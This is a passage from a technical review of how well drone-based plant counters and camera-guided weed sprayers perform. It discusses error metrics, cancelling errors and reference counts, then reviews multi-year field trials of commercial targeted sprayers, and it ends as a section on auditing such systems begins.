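Counters A, B and C have the same MAE, but their errors would affect a farmer differently. Counter A gets the field total exactly right. Counter B is always 10% low, which is easy to correct for as long as the error stays the same. Counter C is perfect in three plots but misses 40 plants in the fourth, an error that might prompt needless replanting there.

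The maize counter in *An Efficient Additive Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer for Point-Level Maize Localization* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) resembles counter C. Its MAE was 7.1 plants per image. The paper also gives a "mean squared error" of 25.4, which must be the RMSE, because a mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the MAE (about 50). Some images therefore had errors much larger than seven plants. The researchers attribute such errors to hidden plants, irregular spacing and extreme light.

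Many papers also report the correlation between predicted and true counts. A counter that found exactly half the plants in every plot would have a perfect correlation, so a high correlation does not rule out a large bias.

### How misses and false alarms cancel

If a row has 100 crop plants and the software misses 15 of them but counts 15 weeds as crop, it reports the correct total of 100. Its precision and recall, however, are both 85%.

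The number of correct detections equals the estimated count times precision, and it also equals the true count times recall. It follows that

estimated count / true count = recall / precision

The total is therefore right whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are low.

This happened in a cotton trial at a Texas research farm. Swaminathan, Rajan and colleagues (2026, *Integrating spectral and morphological plant features with decision-tree models*) counted seedlings in drone images over three seasons, using a colour threshold instead of a neural network to find the plants. They checked the results against hand counts in five one-square-metre areas per plot.

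| Year | Precision | Recall | Plants per m², by hand | Plants per m², by software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 4.83 | 4.82 | −0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 8.00 | 6.96 | −13% |
| 2022 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 7.56 | 5.54 | −27% |

In 2020, the software missed 12% of the plants, and 12% of its detections were false, so its density estimate was almost exactly right. In 2021, a smaller share of its detections were false, but the count was worse because fewer false detections offset the misses. In 2022, the plants grew in clusters that the software could not separate. It missed 35% of the plants, and its count was more than a quarter too low.

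A total that is right only because errors cancel can go wrong when conditions change. If the farmer in the invented example killed all the weeds, the software would report 85 plants instead of 100, although no crop plant had died. In a row where it mistook 40 weeds for crop, it would report 125.

Even when the total is accurate, the software may put plants in the wrong places and so hide gaps in the rows. Kozhekin, Genaev and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Detection in RGB Images from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested neural networks on stitched drone images of Russian fields. In squares of 20 by 20 metres, the best network's counts correlated above 0.98 with counts from hand-marked images. But the researchers found that some of the network's measures of planting pattern differed enough from the hand-marked ones to risk wrong conclusions about the field.

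A test must match individual detections to individual plants to expose errors that cancel out in the count. The Global Wheat Challenges of 2020 and 2021, open competitions to detect wheat heads, did this. *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers divided correct detections by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The invented row would score 85/115, or 74%, on that measure. Entrants trained models on European images, and the organisers tested the models on images from other continents. The 2021 winner scored 70%, compared with 47% for the organisers' baseline model. The winner did better mostly because it missed fewer heads, but small heads remained a problem.

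A test of this kind also needs a sensible tolerance for position. Li and colleagues' maize counter had an F1 score of only 62.8%, but the researchers averaged it over tolerances of at most 2.38 centimetres. A mark three centimetres from a plant's centre therefore counted as both a miss and a false alarm, although it did not change the total count.

### Overlapping leaves and late seedlings

Overlapping leaves mostly cause undercounts, because two plants can look like one. Covering more of the field does not average out this error. The problem grows with density. *Estimation of Wheat Plant Density at Early Stages Using High Resolution Imagery* found that accuracy declined slightly above 350 plants per square metre.

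Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Object Detection with Geometry-Aware Clustering to Distinguish Overlapping Plants*, tried to correct such errors after detection. They photographed eggplant and tomato on two New Jersey farms and collected cases where the detector had drawn one box around two plants. A second detector located the leaves or branches inside each box. Because these radiate from the stem, lines drawn along them should cross near each plant's centre. The software then checked whether the crossing points, or the centres of the leaves, formed one cluster or two.

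The best version correctly classified whether a box held one plant or two for 80% of the tomato boxes, and the F1 score for eggplant was 0.89. Each crop had only 20 test boxes, so one box changes accuracy by five percentage points. Half of the boxes held two plants and none held more, which makes the test simpler than counting plants in a dense field.

Flying earlier reduces overlap between plants but misses those that have not yet emerged. Cotton emerged unevenly in Swaminathan and colleagues' 2020 trial, so they updated the count with images from later flights. The software added a plant if it stood within five centimetres of the row line and did not overlap a plant already on the map. This method requires several flights, and their images must be aligned accurately because a shift of a few centimetres could make an old plant look new.

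The best time for a single flight depends on the crop. *Estimates of maize plant density from UAV RGB images* (2021) used images taken about a month after sowing, when the maize had three to five leaves and the plants hardly overlapped. A farmer who might have to replant would want the count sooner.

### Duplicates, weeds and faulty reference counts

Drone photographs normally overlap so that software can align them. In the same maize study, consecutive photographs overlapped by 80% and neighbouring flight lines by 60%. A plant in the middle of the field appeared in an average of 1/(0.2 × 0.4), or 12.5, photographs. Adding up the counts from every photograph would have inflated the total more than twelvefold. The researchers kept only photographs that were taken from nearly straight above and showed a whole plot with little blur.

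For whole fields, the usual solution is to stitch the photographs into one large image. This image is too big for most networks, so the software cuts it into tiles, which can again cause double counting. If the tiles overlap, a plant near an edge appears in more than one, and if they don't, the edge can split a plant into two parts that the software counts separately. David and colleagues cut large wheat images into tiles with a 22% overlap for some of the models they tested, then merged boxes that covered the same head.

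Weeds between the rows are fairly easy to exclude because crop plants stand in lines. Swaminathan and colleagues removed every detected plant that was too far from a row, but this doesn't remove weeds inside the row. *Capturing Maize Stand Heterogeneity Across Yield-Stability Zones Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAV)* reports precision and recall above 95% in every plot, but still lists weeds within rows among the problems to solve before using the method on whole fields.

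The human reference count can be wrong too. People lose track, and they usually count only small samples of a field that may vary a lot. In the cotton trial, the software's density estimate was higher in the hand-counted squares than across whole plots in all three years. In 2020, the figures were 4.82 and 4.44 plants per square metre, a difference of almost 9%. Scaling the hand counts up to the whole plot would therefore probably have overstated the number of plants, even if people had counted every square perfectly.

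Two of the wheat datasets that David and colleagues used show how much the design of a reference count matters. In Australia, researchers averaged two people's counts of the heads inside a frame and photographed the same frame. In France, people counted heads in a different part of the plot from the one photographed. Differences between image and field counts in the French data therefore include real variation within the plot as well as model errors.

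Many studies avoid fieldwork by having people mark the plants in the images. This gives a reference count for exactly the same area, but a plant hidden under a neighbour's leaves is missing from both the annotator's count and the model's, so the test records no error. Such a test measures how closely the model's count matches the number of plants a person can see in the image, which may be lower than the number growing in the field.

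### Counting unfamiliar species

Most counting models work for one species, and developers need new labelled images for each additional crop. TasselNetV4 is meant to count any plant. The user draws boxes around up to three examples in an image, and the model counts everything that resembles them. It has separate counters for small, medium and large plants and chooses between them by the size of the examples.

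Hu and colleagues trained the model on 65 categories of plants and plant parts. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 16.0 on 40 other categories and 8.9 on photographs of 32 species from Somalia, none of which were in the training data. The error was lower in the Somali test mainly because those images contained fewer plants. As a share of all the plants in the images, the errors were similar, at 26% and 28%. However, the average percentage error per image was −5% in the first test and +32% in the Somali test, so the model tended to overcount the Somali plants. Images with few plants weigh heavily in that average, because counting six plants instead of three is an error of 100%.

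The researchers also compared TasselNetV4 with models built specifically for maize tassels. TasselNetV4 had an MAE of 11.8 without training on the maize dataset, while four earlier TasselNet models trained on that dataset had MAEs between 4.9 and 6.6. Fine-tuning TasselNetV4 on the same training images reduced its MAE to 5.5. Hu and colleagues infer that the specialised models are partly overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of this dataset that would not help elsewhere. That is plausible, but fine-tuning may instead have taught TasselNetV4 what maize tassels look like. Testing all the models on tassels from another source would help to distinguish the two explanations.

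Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Plant Taxonomy Meets Plant Counting*, using 10,000 images of 242 species with 678,050 marked plants or plant parts. The categories in the test set, such as the fruit of one species, did not appear in the training set. On the validation images, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, TasselNetV4 had the lowest error of 11 models, with an MAE of 13.2. On the test images, its MAE rose to 23.0, and LOCA, a model that predicts density maps, did best with 17.5. Xu and colleagues think TasselNetV4's settings were fitted too closely to the validation images. Even LOCA's error was about a quarter of the average count of 68 objects per image.

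Xu and colleagues conclude that density-based models count plants better than detectors do, but their results support this only weakly. The two best models on the test images were density-based, but the two detectors came third and fifth, ahead of most of the density-based models.

Overlap seems to cause more counting error than large numbers alone. LOCA's average error was 141.5 for *Brassica*, the genus of cabbage and rapeseed, in images with an average of 228 objects, and 67.4 for maize, with an average of 172. But in microscope images with more than 100 objects, its error was only 5.9. Plants in a field hide one another, whereas microscopic structures such as leaf pores lie side by side. The dataset is only a rough guide to stand counts, because just 270 of its 10,000 images show whole plants or canopies. Most show fruit or flowers.

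### Stand counts on farms

Farmers use stand counts to decide whether to replant. A sales manager at the seed company Pioneer told AgriNews (2025) that the counts also help them decide how much grain to sell in advance and whether to add fertiliser. Pioneer counts individual corn plants from drones, but in soybean it looks for gaps in the rows.

The most urgent use of a plant count is deciding whether to replant. The farmer has to compare the likely yield of a thin stand with that of a new crop sown later, and the count is only one part of the calculation. Golden Harvest's *simplify corn replant decisions* also lists seed cost and availability, possible pests and crop insurance. Illinois Extension (2025) warns that drone missions combining plant health analysis with stand counts usually deliver results too late for replanting, and adds that farmers don't normally need to analyse the whole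 field.

Most of the accuracy figures above come from research plots or public image collections. A small test in a grower's soybean field gives a better idea of what a farmer might get from commercial software. In *Evaluation of Digital Ag Tools on Soybean Stand Count*, Pereira de Oliveira and Lena (2023) counted plants by hand at 48 places across six acres, then flew a drone with Sentera's Field Agent software over the same area.

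| Method | Plants per acre | Difference from hand count |
|---|---|---|
| Hand count | 105,000 | – |
| Drone at 50 feet, default setting with gaps between photographs | 72,000 | −31% |
| Drone at 50 feet, photographs side by side | 78,000 | −26% |
| Drone at 20 feet, with gaps between photographs | 110,000 | +5% |

The grower had sown 130,000 seeds per acre, so the hand count implies that 81% of them had produced plants, while the drone count at the default setting implies 55%. If the grower had planned to replant below 80,000 plants per acre, the counts from both flights at 50 feet would have led to replanting a field well above that limit.

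Pereira de Oliveira and Lena blame the errors on overlapping leaves and blurred images. The leaves overlapped just as much when the drone flew at 20 feet, so the low resolution at 50 feet was probably the larger problem. Photographing more of the field from 50 feet barely helped, which suggests that the error came from the detections rather than the choice of sampling spots. The good result at 20 feet is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared only averages, not individual plants, and missed plants and false detections may have cancelled out.

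Farmers have already based replanting decisions on drone counts. *counting corn*, an article in John Deere's magazine, describes a drone count of 28,500 corn plants per acre in a field with heavy cover-crop residue. This was close enough to the target that the farm did not replant. It is a single favourable anecdote, and there is still little evidence on how good these decisions are. Neither this account nor the soybean test compared the yield or profit from decisions based on drone counts with those based on hand counts, and neither examined the use of drone counts in insurance claims.

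## What field trials of commercial weed sprayers have measured

Researchers have tested commercial weed sprayers more thoroughly than commercial plant counters. They have checked whether the spray reached individual weeds, counted the weeds that survived to harvest and measured how much herbicide the machines saved. In some trials, targeted spraying controlled weeds as well as broadcast spraying did. In another, weed density rose thirteenfold in two years. Most of the difference in results comes from the sprayer's sensitivity setting and the herbicides applied to the soil beforehand.

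### Nearly 8,000 marked weeds

The most detailed evidence on whether the spray hits its targets comes from 11 experiments that Avent and colleagues ran in 2022 with John Deere's See & Spray system. Five were in soybean, three in corn and three in cotton, across Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina. Each experiment compared broadcast spraying with targeted spraying at the highest, medium and lowest sensitivity (thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9), starting 14, 21 or 28 days after planting.

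Before each pass, the researchers put numbered wooden stakes beside weeds in the middle furrow of the plot and recorded each weed's species, height, width and position. They also checked that the stakes did not set off the nozzles. The herbicide contained a blue dye, and the researchers counted a weed as treated if it had dye on it after the pass. Treatment success is the share of marked weeds that the spray reached, whether or not they died.

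The researchers marked 7,971 weeds and analysed 7,164 of them. They left out species with too few observations or no misses, and all weeds taller and wider than 25.4 centimetres, which the sprayer never missed. For example, they excluded common cocklebur because the sprayer hit all 52 plants. Leaving out weeds that the sprayer always hit makes the overall results look slightly worse than they were.

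To separate the effects of the different factors, Avent and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability p that the spray hits a weed:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × threshold + β₂ × width + β₃ × height + …

The remaining terms cover weed density, position, crop and species group. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a hit, or the number of hits for each miss. The decision threshold had by far the largest effect on these odds.

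The paper's abstract gives a treatment success of 98.0% to 48.3% "across sensitivity settings" for pigweeds (here Palmer amaranth and waterhemp) of median size, 1.9 centimetres tall and 2.5 wide. A reader would take this to mean that the sprayer misses about 2% of such seedlings at the highest sensitivity and 51.7% at the lowest.

The first of these numbers is too low, because the 98.0% appears to be the success rate for broadcast spraying, which the researchers entered in the formula as a threshold of zero. According to the paper, the odds of a hit at a threshold of 0.9 are 0.0192 times the odds at zero. A success rate of 98.0% means odds of 49, and 49 × 0.0192 is 0.94, or a success rate of about 48%. The same calculation gives about 89% for the highest sensitivity, which is consistent with the paper's 91.1% success rate at that sensitivity for slightly taller pigweeds between soybean rows.

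The table shows the paper's figures for broadcast spraying and the lowest sensitivity setting. The figures for the other two settings are calculated from these with the formula.

| Weeds (median height × width in cm) | Broadcast | Highest | Medium | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningglories (3.8 × 5.1) | 99.6% | 98% | 93% | 84.4% |
| Grasses (3.2 × 5.1) | 99.1% | 95% | 85% | 70.3% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds (1.3 × 1.3) | 99.1% | 95% | 84% | 68.8% |
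| Prickly sida and velvetleaf (1.3 × 1.5) | 98.9% | 94% | 80% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge (7.6 × 8.3) | 98.5% | 92% | 75% | 55.8% |
| Pigweeds (1.9 × 2.5) | 98.0% | 89% | 69% | 48.3% |

Of 10,000 median pigweeds, the sprayer would miss about 1,100 at the highest sensitivity, 3,100 at medium and 5,170 at the lowest.

### Size, species and position

Small weeds are harder to hit. Each additional centimetre of height raised the odds of a hit by 7%, and each additional centimetre of width by 15%. Width probably matters more because the cameras view the plants from above. At medium sensitivity, the sprayer had a 73% chance of hitting a pigweed 2.5 centimetres tall and wide between soybean rows. Those odds imply a chance of about 82% for a plant twice as tall and twice as wide. *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray*, written for farmers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, gives the chance of hitting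 a three-inch (7.6-centimetre) pigweed as 70% at the lowest sensitivity, 82% at medium and 95% at the highest.

A seedling that the sprayer misses can soon grow too tall for the herbicide to control. Palmer amaranth can grow up to 29 centimetres in a week, and glufosinate is unlikely to control weeds taller than about 8 centimetres. Labels require at least five to ten days between glufosinate applications, depending on the crop, and the usual advice is to wait 14 days.

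The table is a poor guide to which species are hardest to detect, because their median sizes differ so much. Pigweeds, for example, have the lowest scores partly because so many were tiny. Among weeds of the same size, yellow nutsedge was the hardest to hit, probably because its thin, upright leaves show little surface to a camera above. Morningglories, which spread over the ground, were among the easiest.

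Weeds in the crop row, where leaves can hide them, were somewhat harder to hit than weeds between the rows. Averaged over the other factors, treatment success was 94.9% in the row and 96.1% between rows. The gap is wider where the sprayer misses more weeds. By the same formula, the pigweed with a 73% chance between the rows has about a 67% chance in the row. Avent and colleagues always sprayed along the rows and expect more misses if a machine crosses the rows at an angle.

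Neither the crop nor weed density made a statistically significant difference. Dense weeds can hide one another, but the researchers think the hidden weeds were hit by spray aimed at their neighbours. A machine with narrower nozzles, or one that opens a single nozzle per weed, could therefore hit fewer weeds with the same detection model.

A plant with some dye on its leaves may also not have received a lethal dose. *Targeted herbicide spraying systems* lists the wrong nozzles, an unsuitable boom height and poor calibration among the causes of weak coverage. The 2022 trials did not measure false alarms, so they cannot show how much of the extra spraying at high sensitivity was wasted.

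### What the average over 11 experiments hides

Avent and colleagues left the experimental site out of their formula because they wanted an estimate that held across all locations. But an average success rate of 69% can mean that every field was close to 69%, or that some were at 90% and others at 45%. A farmer with one of the worse fields would have a serious weed problem despite the same average. This is a realistic possibility, because detection scores in image tests often vary this much between fields.

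Leaving out the site also makes it harder to separate the effect of species from the effect of place. Yellow nutsedge grew only at the sites in Indiana and Mississippi. If the sprayer performed badly there for other reasons, such as the soil or the light, the formula would count some of that as an effect of nutsedge. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the formula treats all 7,164 weeds as independent. Weeds in the same plot shared the same soil, light and pass of the machine.

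The formula also assumes that changing the threshold has the same effect on the odds for every species and crop. The researchers acknowledge that they could not assess particular combinations, such as pigweed in cotton. But they know where each weed stood, so they could use the same data to work out how much the fields differed.

### Three seasons in one Arkansas field

In *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) treated the same 18 soybean plots in Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024 to measure the long-term effect of missed weeds. Six plots received broadcast spraying, six received targeted spraying at the highest sensitivity and six received it at the lowest. All plots received a broadcast soil herbicide at planting and two sprays containing glufosinate during the season.

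At the lowest sensitivity, weed density at spraying time rose from 867 plants per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. The table gives the other main results, with escapes, areas, costs and yields averaged over the three years. Costs cover the two sprays during the season.

| | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer amaranth escapes per hectare at harvest | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
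| Palmer amaranth seedlings from soil samples, 2022 (per m²) | 780 | 569 | 634 |
| Palmer amaranth seedlings from soil samples, 2024 (per m²) | 1,563 | 1,645 | 2,880 |
| Area sprayed, first spray | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second spray | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Cost per hectare | $227.22 | $140.89 | $118.57 |
| Soybean yield (kg per hectare) | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

At the lowest sensitivity, one plant escaped for every seven square metres. Jason Norsworthy, a weed scientist who took part in the trial, explains in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) that the second spray could not control the pigweeds that the first had missed. Those plants then produced seed.

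Missed weeds may not be the only cause, because the first spray of the season also contained the residual herbicide S-metolachlor, which in the targeted plots reached only the sprayed patches. By the second spray, an average of 4,310 new weeds per hectare had emerged at the lowest sensitivity, compared with 840 under broadcast spraying. Seed from weeds that escaped earlier spraying probably accounts for some of these. A two-tank machine that broadcasts the residual herbicide would avoid the patchy coverage, so the result applies most directly to single-tank sprayers.

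### Did the number of seeds in the soil increase?

The germination counts in the paper's table seem to contradict its abstract, which reports that the soil seedbank (the living weed seeds in the soil) did not increase under broadcast spraying or at the highest sensitivity. The researchers collected soil in 2022 and 2024, kept it in a greenhouse and counted the seedlings over repeated cycles of warmth and freezing. Palmer amaranth counts doubled in the broadcast plots, almost tripled at the highest sensitivity and rose to 4.5 times their initial level at the lowest sensitivity.

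The difference arises because the statistical test compared the three treatments with one another and did not test whether the increase within each was greater than zero. The increase at the highest sensitivity was statistically indistinguishable from the increase under broadcast spraying, while the increase at the lowest was significantly larger than both. The trial therefore found no detectable added harm from the highest sensitivity compared with broadcast spraying, but it did not show that the seedbank stayed the same. With only six plots per treatment, it could also have missed a moderate difference between these two treatments.

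The accepted manuscript *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with See and Spray* (2025) reports that the density of weeds above ground rose by 67% a year under both broadcast spraying and targeted spraying at the highest sensitivity. The rise was not statistically significant, though two years at that rate would nearly triple the density. At the lowest sensitivity, density rose by 262% a year.

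Seed from neighbouring plots may have caused some of the increase in the broadcast plots. Palmer amaranth can spread more than five metres from one year to the next, and the harvester blew chaff from plot to plot. If seed from the worst plots reached the others, the measured difference between the settings is smaller than the true difference.

According to the paper's text, the Palmer amaranth seedbank rose 198% at the lowest sensitivity, but an increase from 634 to 2,880 seedlings is 354%.

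### Herbicide savings against future weeds

The highest sensitivity setting saved $86 per hectare compared with broadcast spraying, and the lowest saved $109, after accounting for the cost of the machine, labour and Deere's fee for unsprayed land. The highest setting therefore provided most of the financial benefit without the increase in weeds, and moving to the lowest saved only another $22 per hectare.

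Lovett puts the average cost of a herbicide application during the season at $20 per acre, or about $49 per hectare. One more application because of the escapes would cost a farmer more than twice the additional saving. Lovett also reports an estimate that Arkansas soybean growers could save between $1.6 million and $48 million a year with targeted spraying, but that improper use could cost them more than $60 million a year in additional applications or faster herbicide resistance.

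Plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity yielded 130 kilograms per hectare more than those at the highest, but the researchers report a statistically significant difference only between the lowest sensitivity and broadcast spraying. They find that difference hard to explain, and suggest that soybean plants that received less herbicide had more energy for growth. If the lowest sensitivity did increase yields by 130 kilograms, the gain would be worth $52 per hectare at an assumed price of $400 per tonne, and a farmer could come out ahead for a few years even with the additional application.

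Herbicide resistance could cost far more than an additional application. A larger weed population is more likely to include plants with a resistance gene, and each spraying favours those plants. Researchers have found Palmer amaranth in Arkansas that resists seven of the ways herbicides kill emerged weeds. The three-year trial found an increase in weed numbers, a known risk factor for resistance, but did not test whether the surviving weeds had become more resistant.

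Deere does not intend the lowest sensitivity for ordinary weed control. Avent and colleagues recommend it for large targets, such as volunteer crops (plants grown from the previous year's spilled seed), and advise at least the high setting for pigweed. Farmers still have reasons to turn the sensitivity down, including lower herbicide bills and regulatory credit for spraying less of the field. Nobody has published a comparable multi-year trial of the medium setting, at which the sprayer misses about three in ten median-sized pigweeds.

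### Why other trials found equally good control

The same Arkansas group ran four earlier soybean trials in 2021 and 2022 and found little difference between targeted and broadcast spraying. According to the group's summary in the three-year study, both methods controlled at least 94% of Palmer amaranth after the first spray of the season, and control of all the weeds evaluated was at least 98% by the end of the season. The researchers used a medium sensitivity, so these results seem hard to reconcile with the many misses at that setting in the 2022 trials.

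The soil herbicides largely explain this. Suppose they prevent 95 of every 100 weeds from growing, and the sprayer hits and kills 70% of the other five. Together, the treatments control 98.5% of the weeds. Broadcast spraying might control 99.9%. That difference is hard to see when researchers rate plots by eye, as they did in these trials, even though the sprayer in this example missed 30% of the weeds that came up. The researchers also tilled the soil before planting, sprayed while the weeds were small and followed dicamba with glufosinate, so weeds that survived one treatment often received another.

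The favourable results still matter, because farmers combine treatments and a sprayer that performs well as part of a good combination is useful. But a rating of 98% control is weak evidence of how reliably the cameras find weeds, and even a few survivors can replenish the seedbank. One Palmer amaranth plant can produce as many as 600,000 seeds. In the same trials, the weeds that survived targeted spraying had often emerged beneath the soybean leaves and appeared above them only when the leaves began to fall.

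Researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln tested a Greeneye sprayer in corn in 2022 and a John Deere sprayer in soybean in 2023 (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*). They set each machine to its highest detection level. In the corn plots, one tank always broadcast a mixture that included residual herbicides, while the second tank either stayed off, sprayed only the detected weeds or broadcast as well. The table gives weed control three weeks after the last spray.

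| Crop and weed | First tank only | Targeted | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, Palmer amaranth | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Corn, giant foxtail | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| Soybean, waterhemp | – | 90% | 88% |
| Soybean, kochia | – | 98% | 97% |
| Soybean, common lambsquarters | – | 78% | 75% |

None of the differences between targeted and broadcast spraying was statistically significant. The corn result is useful evidence for the Greeneye sprayer, especially on giant foxtail, where the first tank alone left much more of the weed to control. Palmer amaranth was an easier test because the first tank had already achieved 93% control.

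The soybean result is much weaker evidence about detection. The researchers used no residual herbicide there, the plots were very weedy, and the machine saved no more than 5% of the herbicide. It was therefore spraying almost the whole area, and a sprayer with poor weed recognition would have achieved similar control by covering the same area.

### What determines the savings

In the corn trial, the Greeneye sprayer saved 94% of the herbicide in its second tank on the first spray and 87% on the second. Leise and colleagues attribute most of the difference from the soybean results to the residual herbicide applied at planting, which had left few weeds to spray. The crop, the year and the sprayer also differed.

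Corn trials with Deere's small research sprayer showed a similar pattern. In 2023, the machine sprayed an average of 86% of the area at six sites where soil herbicides had controlled weeds poorly. The researchers added two more soil herbicides in 2024, and the average fell to 52%. The 2024 trials included only three of the sites, so the added herbicides may not account for the whole drop.

Savings fall quickly as weeds spread, because the machine sprays a much larger area than the weed itself covers. On the curve fitted to the corn data, the sprayer covers about 63% of the ground when weeds cover 2%, and more than 90% when weeds cover 20%. This probably helps explain why the lowest sensitivity in the three-year trial saved so little additional herbicide. Many of the small weeds the machine missed were in areas it would have sprayed anyway because of larger weeds nearby.

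These trials suggest that soil herbicide is still worth paying for after a farmer buys a targeted sprayer, because good control before emergence increases the savings from targeted spraying and leaves fewer weeds for the cameras to find. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) adds that more weeds generally appear during the season when these herbicides break down early. Savings can therefore vary between years even with the same products and settings.

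### ONE SMART SPRAY in Kansas and Illinois

In a crop, the Bosch and BASF system recognises the rows and sprays the green plants between them. The earlier Kansas savings figures came from one trial in a larger study, *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control* (Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined four herbicide programmes with broadcast spraying and with the system's Efficacy, Balanced and Savings settings. Six weeks after the in-crop spray, they estimated by eye how much of the ground between the middle two rows had weeds.

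In Kansas soybean in 2023, weeds covered 1.8% of the ground between the rows after broadcast spraying, 3.4% with the Efficacy setting, 5.5% with Balanced and 4.4% with Savings. The difference between Efficacy and broadcast spraying was not statistically significant. Results varied more in 2022, when weed cover with Efficacy ranged from 1% to 23% depending on the herbicide programme. The study does not show how well the system controlled weeds within the rows, because the researchers rated only the ground between them.

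The Savings setting did not reliably cost less than the other settings. In Illinois corn, average herbicide costs were $129 per hectare with Efficacy, $158 with Balanced and $128 with Savings, compared with $188 for broadcast spraying. Efficacy was not significantly more expensive than the other two settings in any field where the researchers measured costs, so they recommend it, just as the Arkansas researchers recommend high sensitivity on Deere's machine.

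The herbicide programme mattered at least as much as the setting. Spraying only detected weeds, without any residual herbicide, was the cheapest programme but left too many weeds. In Kansas corn in 2023, weeds covered 15.1% of the ground under this programme, compared with 5.5% where the researchers also applied residual herbicides at planting and later.

Another programme addressed missed weeds by broadcasting a base dose of herbicide over the whole plot and adding more wherever the sprayer detected a weed. Small weeds that the cameras missed still received a dose within the label's recommended range. In soybean, this programme left the least weedy ground at every location, but the base dose reduced the herbicide savings.

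### Research machines, sponsors and software updates

Most of these trials used small research machines. Deere's version has the same cameras and processors as the commercial sprayer, but only ten nozzles on a short boom attached to a tractor. A full-size boom is about 36 metres long and can bounce or sway on rough ground, which changes the camera's view and where the spray lands. Barnhart and colleagues drove their machine at 8 to 9.7 kilometres per hour, well under half the top speed of Deere's commercial sprayers. The three-year trial used a more realistic speed of 19.3 kilometres per hour.

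The manufacturers were also closely involved. Three of the people who wrote the 2022 study worked for Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed See & Spray. Deere and Blue River paid for the research and supplied the machine. Blue River also funded the three-year trial, together with the United Soybean Board, a farmers' organisation. BASF supported the ONE SMART SPRAY study, and one of its employees ran the Illinois experiments. The researchers still published damaging results about the lowest sensitivity. But a machine with technical support from its maker is probably in better condition than many machines on farms, so the trials may show performance close to its best.

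Software updates make it harder to apply the results to today's sprayers. Avent and colleagues warn that their 2022 figures may underestimate current performance, because Deere has improved the system since. In the three-year trial, the detection model changed whenever Deere updated its commercial version. The trial therefore realistically tested what a customer would have experienced, but it cannot show how the versions compared. Barnhart and colleagues also received new software between seasons, and the difference between Efficacy and broadcast spraying was smaller afterwards. They credit the update, although the weather and the number of weeds had also changed.

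All of the trials took place in the American Midwest and South, in corn, soybean or cotton. They do not cover the wheat, barley and canola that Deere's newest model supports, or regions with other soils and weeds.

### Narrow spray patterns and lasers

Some newer machines treat much smaller areas, which makes their errors more harmful. GROW's *Ultra-Precise Target Sprayers Could Offer Future with More Herbicide Options*, an article from a weed-management network, describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison trial of a sprayer that leaves an unsprayed safety zone around each crop plant, a feature vegetable growers already use. The researchers wanted to know whether it would also let farmers spray glufosinate among corn and soybean plants that are not resistant to it. If the sprayer mistakes one of these plants for a weed, the herbicide can kill it, while a wider safety zone would leave more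 of the weeds closest to the crop untreated.

Lasers leave even less room for error, because they have to hit the plant itself and don't accidentally treat undetected weeds nearby. Researchers from Rutgers and Cornell universities tested a laser weeder from the American company Carbon Robotics in vegetable fields. One of them, Thierry Besançon, recalls in Rutgers University's *Blast Them* that weeds were only half a centimetre from crop seedlings and that the laser did not damage the crop. Compared with untreated plots, several laser passes reduced the number of weeds by at least 66% and their total mass at the end of the season by at least 97%. The remaining weeds were mostly small. Crop mass was at least 30% higher than with herbicides, and stunting did not exceed 1%. A trained technician operated the demonstration unit used in the trials, and the researchers called for tests of commercial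 models with more lasers and faster processing.

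## How to test a system before and during use

Research teams spent whole seasons on field trials of commercial sprayers, and some manufacturers have updated their software since. Anyone checking a current machine needs a smaller test that they can repeat after each update.

### The claim and the test fields

An audit begins with a claim precise enough for test results to disprove, such as that at medium sensitivity the spray reaches at least 95% of soybean weeds taller than two centimetres. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a machine that sprayed the whole field would reach every weed. *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying* (Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues, 2020) sets both limits for a robot that sprays volunteer potatoes in sugar beet, requiring it to hit more than 95% of the potatoes and fewer than 5% of the beets.

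A test result applies only to similar conditions, so the tester should record each field's crop growth stage, weed species and sizes, soil, light and weather.

Test images should come from fields and seasons that supplied no training images. Many studies instead split one collection of images at random, which can put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. Sanchez and Zhang (2022), in *Evaluation of a CNN-Based Modular Precision Sprayer in Broadcast-Seeded Field*, took 877 images from videos recorded over about a week on one farm and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to validation. Two frames of the same video can show the same plants, so the model may have trained on some of the plants in its validation images.

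Keeping different parts of one field apart prevents such duplicates, but it doesn't test the model on a new field. *WeedsGalore* (Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2025) used drone images of a maize field near Potsdam, taken on four dates. It divided the field into 12 patches and used eight for training, two for validation and two for testing, so that no location appeared in more than one group. Its DeepLabv3+ network reached an average overlap score (mIoU) of 79% to 83% on the test patches, depending on whether it received infrared as well as colour images. On another field the following year, it reached 53%, a drop that the test-patch scores did not predict. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second field also contained later growth stages and the researchers labelled only 90 square metres of it.

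Independent testers rarely know which fields supplied the training images, so their safest choice is a farm where the manufacturer has never collected images.

### Marking plants and recording hits

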